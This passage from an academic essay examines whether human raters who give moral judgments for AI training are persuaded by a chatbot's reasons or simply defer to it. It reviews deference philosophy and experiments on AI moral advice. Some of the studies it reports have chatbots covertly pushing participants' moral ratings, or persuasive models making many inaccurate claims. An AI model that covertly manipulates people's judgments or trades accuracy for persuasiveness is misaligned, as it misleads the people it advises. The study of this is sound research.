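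Defenders of moral deference have good replies. Paulina Sliwa, in a passage Lackey quotes, considers someone who worries that her moral judgment is biased. Thinking harder may not help her, because the same bias will affect her further thoughts, and she may talk herself out of good advice. Advice is useful here because it is "a means to put an end to one's reflections". A niece who badly wants the $2,000 might do better to ask a sensible friend and follow the friend's advice.

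David Enoch argues for deference on the grounds of moral risk. If you know that someone else is more likely to judge correctly, and your mistake would wrong a third party, refusing to defer exposes the third party to an avoidable risk. It would be self-indulgent to let the uncle bear this risk so that you can exercise your own moral understanding.

Raz's argument from track records goes further and supports complete deference. If an authority is right more often than you are, then whenever you overrule it, you accept your own higher rate of error. Zagzebski supports this with studies in which people and rats predicted whether a light would flash red or green. If green comes up 75% of the time, a rat that always picks green is right 75% of the time, while a person who picks green on a random three quarters of trials is right only 62.5% of the time.

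Lackey answers that an even better policy is to follow the authority except when it is clearly wrong. To do that, you must keep weighing your own evidence, which complete deference forbids. People who defer completely also pay little attention to other evidence, so they have little to rely on if they stop trusting the authority.

All three defences require you to know who judges better, so they face McGrath's problem. Lackey thinks we can often get round it by looking for other qualities in an adviser, such as clear explanation, good listening and open-mindedness. That is sensible advice for choosing a hospital ethicist, but it is less helpful with chatbots because a developer can train a model to sound clear and attentive even if its moral advice is poor.

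A rater's position also differs from the niece's. The niece has to decide by the weekend, and deferring might lead her to treat her uncle better. The rater has nothing to gain from the $2,000, so she has less need of protection from her own bias. Deferring to the chatbot may be reasonable from her point of view, but her rating then gives the developer little that it couldn't get by asking the chatbot directly. Howell's worry about her character isn't really the developer's concern. Hills's objection matters more, because the developer asks raters about thousands of slightly different cases, and someone who understands why the promise matters is better able to notice when a change in the facts should change the answer.

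### What makes a reason good

To be persuaded by reasons, a rater only has to assess them and find them good. She may be mistaken, so a developer that wants raters to change their minds for good reasons needs its own standard for judging those reasons. For a question about calories, a good reason is one that points towards the correct answer. For the question of whether the user should keep the promise, the standard must not already assume an answer.

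A modest standard is that a reason's factual premises must be true. The point about the other offers fails if the uncle never had any. People can often check facts like this, and those who disagree about the promise can agree on the result. But true statements can still mislead. A chatbot could accurately describe the debts the user would repay with the $2,000 and how forgiving her uncle is, while leaving out his bad back. Some arguments also don't depend on any disputed fact. Fact-checking can't settle a moral claim such as "a better offer doesn't cancel a promise."

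Alternatively, a good reason could be one that is relevant by the rater's own values. If she cares about being someone her family can rely on, the uncle's situation is relevant to her, and a rating that takes it into account still expresses her own outlook. This standard suits a developer that wants to represent people's views. But under it, a rater who thinks retired people's time is worthless would count the uncle's retirement as an excellent reason to let him down. The standard also excludes arguments that rightly change what someone values. If an argument convinces a person who had never cared about animal suffering that she should, it appeals to something outside her existing values. Yet a chatbot that selects whichever considerations suit each user's outlook would easily meet the standard.

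We could also require a reason to survive the best counterargument. Someone might answer the point about the uncle's other offers by saying that the user could spend $500 of her earnings on professional movers, who would do a better job. A reason that still has force after that reply is stronger than one nobody has challenged. But it is hard to decide who should supply the counterargument and who should judge whether it succeeds. If the chatbot that gave the reason also writes the reply, it may overlook the same things twice. If raters judge the exchange, style can mislead them, and Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. On contested questions, good arguments for both sides may survive, so a change of mind in either direction could meet this standard.

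Finally, a good reason might be one that the rater still endorses after reflection. Zagzebski's similar test for trusting an authority is whether the resulting belief is more likely to survive your own conscientious reflection than one you would have reached alone. This test would exclude many snap judgments and some flattery. Lackey objects that it would also approve the beliefs of white supremacists and cults. Someone who grew up in such a group judges its teachings by beliefs the group gave her, so they pass easily, especially if the group is insular. A rater who has discussed moral questions with one chatbot for a year could have a milder version of this problem, because some of the views she uses to test its advice may have come from it.

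The seriousness of these objections depends partly on which reading of "no ground truth" is correct. If nothing makes a moral answer correct beyond people's own views, a reason may only need to be relevant by the rater's values, and her low opinion of retired people would be objectionable only by other people's standards. If the correct answer is what ideal judges would conclude, true premises and careful reflection matter because they bring the rater closer to being such a judge. If there is a hidden moral fact, a reason could meet all four standards and still lead her away from it.

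People agree more easily on which moral reasons are bad than on which are good. "Keep the promise, because your uncle's name has five letters" is irrelevant by almost anyone's values, even if the name does have five letters. A developer can therefore look for deference without first deciding which moral reasons are good, by checking whether raters follow advice backed by reasons like this one. A rater who follows it is either deferring or not paying attention. The test is limited, because a rater who rejects such advice might still follow any recommendation that comes with a respectable-looking argument.

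## Experiments that change the reasons and keep the recommendation

A researcher can't find out what one rater would have thought if she had read different advice. But the researcher can randomly assign people to groups that read the same recommendation with different justifications, and compare how far each group's judgments shift. If the reasons do the persuading, people who read good ones should move further than people who read none. If people defer, both groups should move equally far. The average contribution of the reasons is

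shift with the recommendation and reasons − shift with the recommendation alone

Two teams have run this test on moral advice from chatbots, and both found that people followed a recommendation without reasons about as readily as one with reasons. This is good evidence that advice without reasons can change moral judgments. It doesn't show that stated reasons make no difference, or that people who read only a recommendation had no reasons in mind.

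### The adviser's label and track record

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with participants in the UK. In one dilemma, which closely resembles the promise case, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what the person should do, and the researchers scored their answers from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

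In Study 1, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him didn't make it detectably more influential.

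The experiment was too small to show that the two labels are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their effects runs from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so one label could have had a much larger effect. The lack of a clear difference is more credible because the earlier trolley experiment also showed little difference between ChatGPT and a human adviser.

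Study 2 tested whether people follow an adviser because it has earned their trust. First, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with everyday problems. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance. Finally, participants returned to their original dilemma and read the sensible advice from Study 1, now attributed to AdviceAI.

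Among people who had used the good version, altruistic advice raised judgments by about 6 points and selfish advice lowered them by about 18, a difference of 24. Among people who had used the useless version, the difference was 29. The confidence interval rules out a bad record reducing the advice's influence by more than about 5 points. Useless earlier advice from AdviceAI therefore made people discount its later advice very little, if at all.

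They may have thought AdviceAI had improved, though. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had used the useless version rated its quality at −33 on average before the final advice and about 1 afterwards.

These results are evidence against the idea that people followed the advice because they trusted the adviser. People may instead have found the reasons good, or they may have deferred to any advice that sounded competent.

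### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues designed Study 3 to separate these explanations. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and received selfish advice. One group read the original advice with its reasons, for instance that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to match the original's length. A third group read that laptops sometimes become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

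| Reasons given for the selfish option | Average change in judgment |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 points towards the selfish option |
| No reasons | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

The researchers report the second and third figures directly. The first follows from the first two groups' combined average of 8.4 points, if those groups were about the same size. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, but the difference between no reasons and absurd reasons clearly was.

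Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice whenever it "seems good enough". On this account, participants look for signs that something is wrong with the advice and, if they find none, move towards what it recommends. The researchers hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would move people away from the recommendation, so they ask readers to treat that result cautiously.

The absurd reasons could have affected people in at least two ways. People may have concluded that AdviceAI had broken down, which would give them no reason either to follow its advice or to move away from it. Or they may have assumed that an adviser that could offer only reasons about squirrels had no good case for the selfish option. The second explanation fits the reversal better, and it implies that people assessed the reasons at least enough to see that they were bad.

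In either case, the bad reason about the uncle's name in the previous section would probably put such participants off, but chatbots rarely give reasons that bad.

The shifts also suggest a realistic value for w, the weight that raters give to advice. The first two groups started at about 25 on average, 75 points from the selfish end of the scale. If we treat the advice as recommending that end, a shift of 7 points means w was about 0.09, and a shift of 10 means it was about 0.13. Both are well below the 0.3 used in earlier examples.

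A small weight on a chatbot's recommendation can matter when opinion is fairly evenly divided. Suppose all 1,000 raters in the promise case give a weight of 0.1 to a chatbot that recommends 20. Their average falls from 55 to 51.5, and the number above the midpoint falls from 600 to about 533. The majority still favours breaking the promise, but the Bradley-Terry score difference falls from 0.41 to about 0.13, so a reward model would learn a preference about a third as strong.

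### The same test on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a similar experiment from May 2023. They returned to the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people only by pushing a stranger to his death. Participants read a question put to ChatGPT and its answer, which recommended either sacrificing one person to save five or not doing so. In half of the conditions, the researchers deleted the arguments from the answer and kept only the sentence stating the recommendation. They also attributed the answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

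The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

If the arguments had helped persuade people, removing them should have narrowed the gap between the two columns. Instead, the gap grew from 43 to 54 points for ChatGPT and from 57 to 59 for the moral advisor. These increases could easily be due to chance, but a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the arguments could have widened the gap by at most about 3 points on average. That is stronger evidence against an effect of reasons in this dilemma than Study 3 provides for the laptop.

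A person's agreement was also weak evidence that the advice was right. When the advice came with an argument, 70% of people agreed with ChatGPT when it said to push, and 73% agreed when it said not to. Without an argument, 77% agreed in both cases. If one of the two answers is correct, people were about equally likely to agree with ChatGPT whether it was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio for each person's agreement is therefore close to 1, as it is for the followers in the previous section who often agree regardless of merit.

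Participants noticed the arguments, rating the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it included an argument and 3.29 when it didn't. Those who had followed ChatGPT also found its advice more plausible than those who had followed the same advice from the moral advisor, although they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and explained it to themselves afterwards. If so, a rater may sincerely report that a chatbot gave her excellent reasons even though those reasons were not what changed her mind.

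The researchers' explanation is that a moral dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers a way out. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, is more tentative and says only that advice might do this. The experiment didn't measure whether people found the dilemma distressing or felt relieved by the advice.

Two features of the experiment may have made the advice look more influential than it would be for a typical rater. As in their earlier experiment, the researchers analysed only participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the recommendation. Many participants may also never have considered whether to push a stranger off a bridge, whereas most people have had to decide whether to keep an inconvenient promise.

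### Reasons that participants already had

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In Study 3, reasons appear to have added about 3 points to the shift, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7, so reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the recommendation. These figures are estimates from the published statistics, but anyone can calculate them exactly from the data Landes and colleagues have made public.

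The effect also varied between experiments by more than those 3 points. In Study 2, the same selfish advice with the same reasons moved people about 18 points after a good version of AdviceAI, compared with about 10 in Study 3.

The recommendation in Study 3 also contained a reason, because it described the selfish option as the one "where you sell the laptop for more money", which is the main argument for choosing it. The trolley question mentioned sacrificing one person to save five others, so anyone who read it already had the main reason for pushing the stranger. The stated arguments in both experiments added detail to considerations that participants could hardly miss.

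A recommendation can prompt people to find reasons for themselves. Suppose a chatbot tells a rater to keep the promise but doesn't say why. She wonders about the reason, realizes how hard it would be for the uncle to find help by next weekend, and changes her mind. She hasn't deferred, but the experiment can't distinguish her from a rater who changed her mind without thinking, because both did so after reading a recommendation with no reasons attached.

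It is also unclear how convincing the good reasons were. In Study 1, participants who read altruistic advice rated its quality at 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read selfish advice rated it at 39. Study 3 used only selfish advice. People who considered its reasons carefully may have found them weak and discounted them, which would be a sign of independent judgment. This doesn't explain why the bare recommendation moved people 7 points, but it weakens the claim that they were insensitive to reasons. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice because it had produced larger changes in Study 2, which made sense statistically but left them with the less convincing arguments.

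Neither experiment included a group that received no advice, so we don't know how much people in Study 3 would have changed their answers merely because they saw the same dilemma twice. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms. If a second look at the laptop dilemma has a similar effect, people might move 3 points towards keeping their word without any advice. The recommendation would then have moved them 10 points instead of 7, and the absurd reasons would have pushed them 4 points the other way instead of 7.

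### When arguments have changed moral judgments

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) asked people to judge a brother and sister who have consensual sex. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument for the same conclusion, that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only when they had extra time to think before answering.

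This comparison has an advantage over Study 3 as evidence about deference, because both arguments supported the same conclusion and neither was as silly as the squirrel argument. The difference therefore suggests that people with time to think noticed how good the argument was. It may also explain why the chatbot experiments found so little. People who read four sentences and immediately move a slider, at about the pace many raters work, may not think enough for the argument's quality to matter.

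Relying heavily on this one result would be unwise. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the 2012 paper. At least one of them concerned a different experiment in the paper, in which people took a short reasoning test before they judged dilemmas. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues repeated the argument experiment in two preregistered studies with Czech students, also called *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). An estimate of the effect of argument strength would be better if it included their data along with the original.

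Other evidence suggests that reasons have only a small effect once people have made up their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, the other option, or both, and then let them choose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the effect was small and most people kept their original choice.

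Those participants received reasons without a recommendation from an adviser, which is the comparison missing from the chatbot experiments. The result offers some support for the view that reasons alone do little. However, people who have just chosen an option may defend it, and the same resistance might also weaken a bare recommendation. We can't tell from this experiment which of the two people resist more.

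Reasons may have more effect when they draw attention to something people hadn't considered. In later experiments, Stanley et al. (2019) asked people about taboo violations that had caused no harm. People judged the violations more severely when the researchers drew attention to harms that could have occurred. Someone could easily overlook a possible harm in a story where nothing goes wrong, but the extra $100 in the laptop dilemma is hard to miss.

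Longer exposure to arguments may also help. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) found that instruction in philosophy changed people's views on questions such as the ethics of abortion and eating meat, and they attribute the change to people relying less on their intuitions. Students in a course have time to raise objections and hear replies, unlike participants who read one short text. Someone who discusses a decision with a chatbot over many messages is somewhere between the two.

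These studies differ too much for a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that reasons have the most influence when they are new to the person and she has time to consider them. Neither was true of the chatbot experiments. In the promise case, a better test would give raters a reason most of them wouldn't think of themselves, such as that the uncle has probably turned down other offers of help.

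### Advice that opposes a first choice

Wolff (2026) also studied people who had already made up their minds, in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In the last of the dissertation's four studies, 356 participants made a choice in each of four dilemmas. They then read two sentences of advice that supported or opposed the choice, and said how likely they were to choose the same way again. Wolff attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a previous participant, shown with a portrait.

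People switched sides in 13.1% of cases when ChatGPT's advice opposed their choice and in 16.7% when a person's advice did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In everyday dilemmas, people who first chose the selfish option switched after altruistic advice about 30% of the time, while those who first chose the altruistic option switched after selfish advice only about 11% of the time. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, advice against the sacrifice changed about 20% of choices, and advice in favour of it changed about 9%.

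This pattern is hard to explain if people accept whatever an adviser recommends. Wolff thinks that people treat advice as a shortcut but are more willing to follow it when it agrees with common moral norms. The pattern may also depend on who received each kind of advice, because only people who had chosen selfishly could receive altruistic advice that opposed their choice. They may have felt slightly guilty and been less sure of themselves than the larger group who had chosen altruistically, which would have made them easier to persuade.

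Landes and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Study 2, where selfish advice changed judgments by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15. The two results are compatible, because participants in Study 2 received advice whether or not they already agreed with it. If most of them leaned towards the altruistic option from the start, as people did in Study 3, altruistic advice gave them little reason to change their judgments. So a developer can't assume that one kind of advice is always more persuasive, because the effect on a pool depends on its raters' initial views and how firmly they hold them.

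Wolff's results differ most from those of Krügel and colleagues on the bridge dilemma. Of the 103 people in Wolff's study who first refused to push the stranger and then read advice to push him, only five changed their minds. Krügel's participants read the advice before they answered, and at least 70% of those advised to push him thought it right to do so. Choosing first may make people less likely to follow later advice, perhaps because they have already worked out their own reasons or because they are reluctant to contradict themselves. Wolff asked people whether they would make the same decision again, which may have added to that reluctance. The samples and the wording of the advice also differed, so the order of choice and advice may not explain the whole gap.

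Some people would have switched without any opposing advice. According to Wolff's statistical model, about 7% of people who had chosen the selfish option in an everyday dilemma switched even when the advice supported that choice, compared with 24% when the advice opposed it. Wolff also found that, among people whose choice the advice opposed, final ratings differed greatly between those who read selfish advice and those who read altruistic advice. These two groups had started on opposite sides, so their final ratings would have differed even if the advice had moved nobody, but Wolff interprets the difference as a shift towards the advice.

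This study didn't vary the reasons, so it can't show whether the people who switched were weighing them. In Wolff's first study, detailed arguments for sacrificing one person to save others had less effect than short advice against it, and he suggests that a long justification can make people think harder and resist. But the advice differed in direction as well as length, so people may just have disliked the recommendation. People also followed advice more often when they called it helpful, but they may have called it helpful because they had followed it.

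### A comparison that would say more

None of these experiments included all four groups needed to separate the effects of a reason and a recommendation. In the promise case, one group of raters would receive no advice. A second would read only that the uncle has probably turned down other offers of help, a third would read only "keep the promise", and a fourth would read both. Every rater would judge the case twice, so the first group would show how often people change their answers without advice.

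Suppose that, after we subtract this change, the recommendation alone moves raters 7 points and the recommendation with the reason moves them 10, much as in Study 3. The reason alone might move them only 3 points, or it might move them all 10. Study 3 is consistent with both possibilities, because nobody in it received the reason alone.

If people's answers vary as much as they did in Study 3, researchers would need more than 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. Study 3 had about 220 per group.

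## Other signs that separate persuasion from lost independence

An experiment with four groups of more than 800 people would be too expensive to repeat for every moral question a developer asks. But raters who weighed a chatbot's reasons should also differ in other ways from raters who deferred to it. They should respond differently when they get the opposite advice, judge alone, consider similar cases or have their answers challenged, although each of these signs can mislead.

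### Opposite advice to matched groups

Suppose 50% of raters who receive no advice say yes to breaking the promise. The developer randomly assigns other raters to read either a chatbot's best case for breaking the promise or its best case for keeping it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the advice.

If support rises by 20 points to 70% in the first group and falls by 20 points to 30% in the second, the raters seem to have followed whichever recommendation they read. If it rises by 20 points in the first group but falls by only 2 in the second, to 48%, the raters seem to have responded to the content and found one case much more convincing than the other. With 1,000 raters per group, the standard error of each shift is about 2.2 points, so the 2-point fall might be due to chance.

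Either reading could be wrong. Reasoned persuasion would also produce equal shifts if both cases were good, and researchers often choose dilemmas where that is likely. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) picked eight scenarios that pilot participants had rated near the middle of an immorality scale, which left room to push ratings either way. In the promise case, a rater might reasonably move towards breaking the promise after reading about the user's debts, or towards keeping it after reading about the uncle's bad back. Each group reads only one side, so equal shifts on a balanced question are weak evidence of deference.

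Unequal shifts can come from raters who ignore the content. Suppose raters mark a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer counts any mark above 50 as support for breaking the promise. Of 1,000 raters, 200 are between 41 and 49, but only 20 are between 51 and 59. The others are more than 10 points from the midpoint. Everyone then moves 10 points towards whatever the chatbot recommends. Advice to break the promise takes 200 raters across the midpoint and raises support by 20 percentage points, while advice to keep it takes 20 across and lowers support by 2. These are the same shifts that seemed to show that content mattered, but here they arise because the raters who leaned towards keeping the promise held their views less firmly.

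Comparing average marks would avoid this problem, since both averages would move by 10 points. But averages are sensitive to the ends of the scale, where many people put their moral judgments. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), 34% to 56% of participants chose one of the two most extreme ratings, depending on the scenario. If 400 of the raters are at 100 and 600 are at 50, advice to break the promise can raise only the 600. If everyone who can move does so by 10 points, that advice raises the average by 6 points, while the opposite advice lowers it by 10.

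The ends of the scale can also hide a real difference between the two cases if the better one supports the side that raters already favour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on UK policy questions. The AI systems' advantage was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the policy, but 3.7 points among those who agreed relatively strongly. The researchers suggest that the second group may have had less room to move on the scale.

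Testing raters with opposite advice is more informative if the developer first asks separate readers to grade the argument for each side. If those readers agree that one argument is much weaker, and it still moves raters as far as the other does, the raters are probably following the recommendation rather than the reasoning.

### Persistence in private

People sometimes give an answer they don't believe when they are with others, which psychologists call normative conformity. In informational conformity, they believe the answer because other people seem to know better. A rater who only went along with others should go back to her old answer once she is alone, while one who was persuaded by reasons should keep her new one.

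However, beliefs adopted out of deference can also last. Someone who takes a physicist's word about phases of matter will probably still believe it next month. Persistence is therefore more useful for telling belief from merely going along than for telling persuasion from deference.

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) compared people's private moral judgments with the verdicts they reached in groups. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), includes an earlier version of the article and describes two experiments. In the first, 73 people in 16 groups read 16 scenarios in which someone disregarded a moral norm to produce a better outcome for more people. They rated how acceptable each decision was, from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the scenarios for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for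 each one. Afterwards, the members rated all 16 scenarios again alone.

The groups' verdicts were more utilitarian (more accepting of these decisions) than their members' private ratings before or after the discussion. The private ratings didn't detectably change from before to after, so the shift seems to have lasted only while people were deciding together.

The results of the second experiment, conducted with 70 people over Zoom, were less clear. The average private rating was 3.87 before the discussion and 4.01 afterwards, and the average group rating was 4.11. More than half of the shift therefore remained in the private ratings, but neither the part that remained nor the part that disappeared was statistically significant.

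Keshmirian attributes the shift to lower stress, because being in a group may make an unpleasant trade-off easier to accept. Participants reported less stress after the group discussion than before it. But they reported even less after the final private ratings, when their judgments had moved back, so stress can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is compromise, since a group that has to agree on a number may settle on one that none of its members believes.

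*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* examines the same difference with a statistical model that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general reluctance to act. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but didn't differ from them in the other two. If this was also true of Keshmirian's groups, their members may have given more weight to consequences, a relevant consideration, while the group was discussing them, and less once they were alone. A rater who returns to her old view may therefore have been responding to reasons during the discussion.

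Private views did change in Navajas and colleagues' experiments with live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and said how confident they were. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a rating. Finally, each person gave a revised individual rating.

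Groups agreed more often when their members' first ratings were close together. They also agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and the person with the lowest rating was not. The person with the middle rating had the most influence on the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with moderate views "confident grays" and think they act as mediators.

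In groups that agreed, the members at the two extremes influenced each other's private ratings. One member's first rating had a weight of 0.33 in predicting the other's revised rating, compared with about 0.01 in groups that failed to agree. These members apparently did more than go along with the group in public, but we can't tell why their ratings changed. A confident moderate may have explained both sides well, or the others may have taken confidence as a sign of good judgment. The groups that agreed may also have had more members who were already willing to change their minds.

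*Deliberation and Polarization*, a 2026 preprint about an experiment with 216 people, reports the opposite result. Groups made their members' decisions more moderate, but this effect vanished once people decided alone again. Jachimowicz (2025) describes the experiment more fully in *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*. Participants had 10 points, worth €0.50 each, to keep or donate to a local organisation that helps refugees. They decided alone, then chatted and voted in groups of three, then decided alone again.

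Among participants who kept more than six points at first, those the researchers grouped with similar people initially kept 9.0 on average, voted to keep 7.2 in the group, and kept 8.6 when they were alone again. Those in mixed groups averaged 8.8, 6.5 and 8.5. Generous participants in mixed groups voted to keep slightly more than they had at first, then also went back to keeping less.

This looks like normative conformity, but donating cost the participants money. Someone whom the discussion had persuaded that she ought to give more might still have kept the points when she chose alone. A rater judging what a stranger owes his uncle has no money at stake, so her private ratings should be a better guide to what she believes.

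### Lasting change from a chatbot that argues either way

Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgments persisted over two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, the immorality of eight actions, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each action, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot whose side depended on their first rating, and then rated the action again.

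For four of the actions, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the actions again.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, although this comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the control actions hardly changed overall.

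Teng and colleagues' own tests don't support their conclusion that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. They based it on an increase in the effect's standardised size, but the change from the second rating to the follow-up was far from statistically significant for leniency (p = 0.69) and for strictness (p > 0.99).

It is also uncertain how much of the effect lasted. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where high or low ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean). This can't easily explain the immediate shifts, because similar control ratings didn't change significantly during the session. By the follow-up, however, control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion. Regression to the mean may therefore explain part of the apparent lasting effect of the arguments for leniency.

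Even if the whole effect lasted, it wouldn't show that the chatbot gave people good reasons. Two participants who first rated the manager's favouritism at 4 and 6 would have heard opposite arguments about the same action, and both might have kept their new views. The chatbot may have raised relevant considerations, since its instructions suggested citing foreseeable harm when it argued for strictness and pressure from the situation when it argued for leniency. But which considerations a participant heard depended on her first rating, not on the merits of the case. If raters used such a chatbot, their ratings would also move towards the middle from both sides, so they would disagree less even if their average rating stayed the same.

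Larger experiments on political opinions also found lasting change. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when models were only told to be as persuasive as possible.

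If people had responded only to the model's recommendation, the facts shouldn't have mattered, so this looks more like reasoned persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use information. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few people could have checked that many claims.

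The 2026 follow-up suggests that the quantity of information matters. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and 4.1 points more than debaters who had coached themselves against the AI that beat them. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to about 51 words per reply and made it respond at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

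If a rater accepts an argument's factual claims without checking them, her new view could last for months and depend on the argument's content, yet rest on false premises. Neither sign would reveal those false premises, so a developer needs to check the facts separately.

### New cases with the same feature

If a reason persuades someone about one case, it should affect her judgment of other cases. Suppose a chatbot tells a rater that the user should keep her promise because the uncle has turned down other offers of help. The developer then asks the rater about a man who promised to drive a colleague to the airport and now wants to cancel. In one version, the colleague turned down another lift because she was counting on him. In the other, that lift is still available.

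If the rater is harsher on cancelling than unadvised raters are in the first version but not in the second, she is probably applying the reason. A rater who remembers only that the user should keep her promise has nothing to apply to the new case. A rater who has concluded that the chatbot is strict about promises will probably be harsher on cancelling in both versions.

Successful transfer is a sign of the understanding that Hills thinks deferring people lack, but it doesn't prove that a rater assessed the reason herself. She may have taken a general principle on trust, such as "don't let down people who have turned away other help", and learned to apply it well. Failure to transfer doesn't prove that she deferred, either. She may think that the colleague can easily take a taxi, which would be a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Testing several new cases would help, because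 they are unlikely to all differ from the original in the same way.

The experiments on AI moral advice described so far didn't test transfer of this kind. Teng and colleagues came closest by also asking how much punishment each person deserved. If a participant comes to think that the manager did nothing very wrong, we might expect her to favour a milder punishment. But the chatbot's arguments for leniency didn't significantly change punishment ratings, and its arguments for strictness raised them significantly only at the follow-up. Perhaps participants changed their answer to one question without changing their view of the person. However, the researchers point out that punishment is a separate response that builds on earlier moral judgments, so the two ratings don't have to change together.

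### Refuting the reason

A developer can also rebut the chatbot's reason and see whether the rater changes her mind again. Suppose the chatbot recommends keeping the promise because removal firms charge double at short notice, and a rater moves from 60 to 48 on the scale. The developer then tells her that local firms charge the same however late people book.

If the price persuaded her, she should go back to about 60. If she deferred to the chatbot's recommendation, she should stay near 48, because the chatbot still recommends keeping the promise. If she deferred only in part, she should end up in between, for instance at 56 if the recommendation accounted for 4 points of the 12-point drop.

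A deferring rater might also go back to 60, because the mistake makes her trust the chatbot less. The developer can test for this by correcting an unimportant detail for another group of raters, such as the chatbot's claim that it will rain on the day of the move. If that correction has the same effect, raters are reacting to the chatbot's unreliability rather than to the loss of a reason. The AdviceAI experiment suggests this reaction may be small, since useless earlier advice barely reduced the influence of later advice.

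Conversely, a rater who judged for herself may stay at 48 because she has since thought of other reasons to keep the promise. The developer could ask for those reasons, although she might invent some to avoid admitting a mistake. If she moves back, she may be deferring to the developer's correction. Such deference matters less when the correction is a plain fact about an invented case, because the developer is entitled to decide those facts.

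Some reasons are hard to remove without adding new ones. The developer could refute the point about the uncle's other offers by saying that nobody else had offered to help, but raters might then think he needs his niece even more. If the developer said instead that two neighbours had offered and were still coming, raters might think the promise hardly mattered. The method also can't remove purely moral reasons, because the developer has no fact to correct.

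### Objections and written explanations

A rater who has thought about a reason should be able to defend it or admit that an objection defeats it. If a rater favours keeping the promise, the developer could remind her that the user can afford professional movers. She might answer that movers won't know which of the uncle's things are fragile, or she might accept the objection and change her rating. A rater who deferred may have nothing to say except that keeping the promise seemed like good advice.

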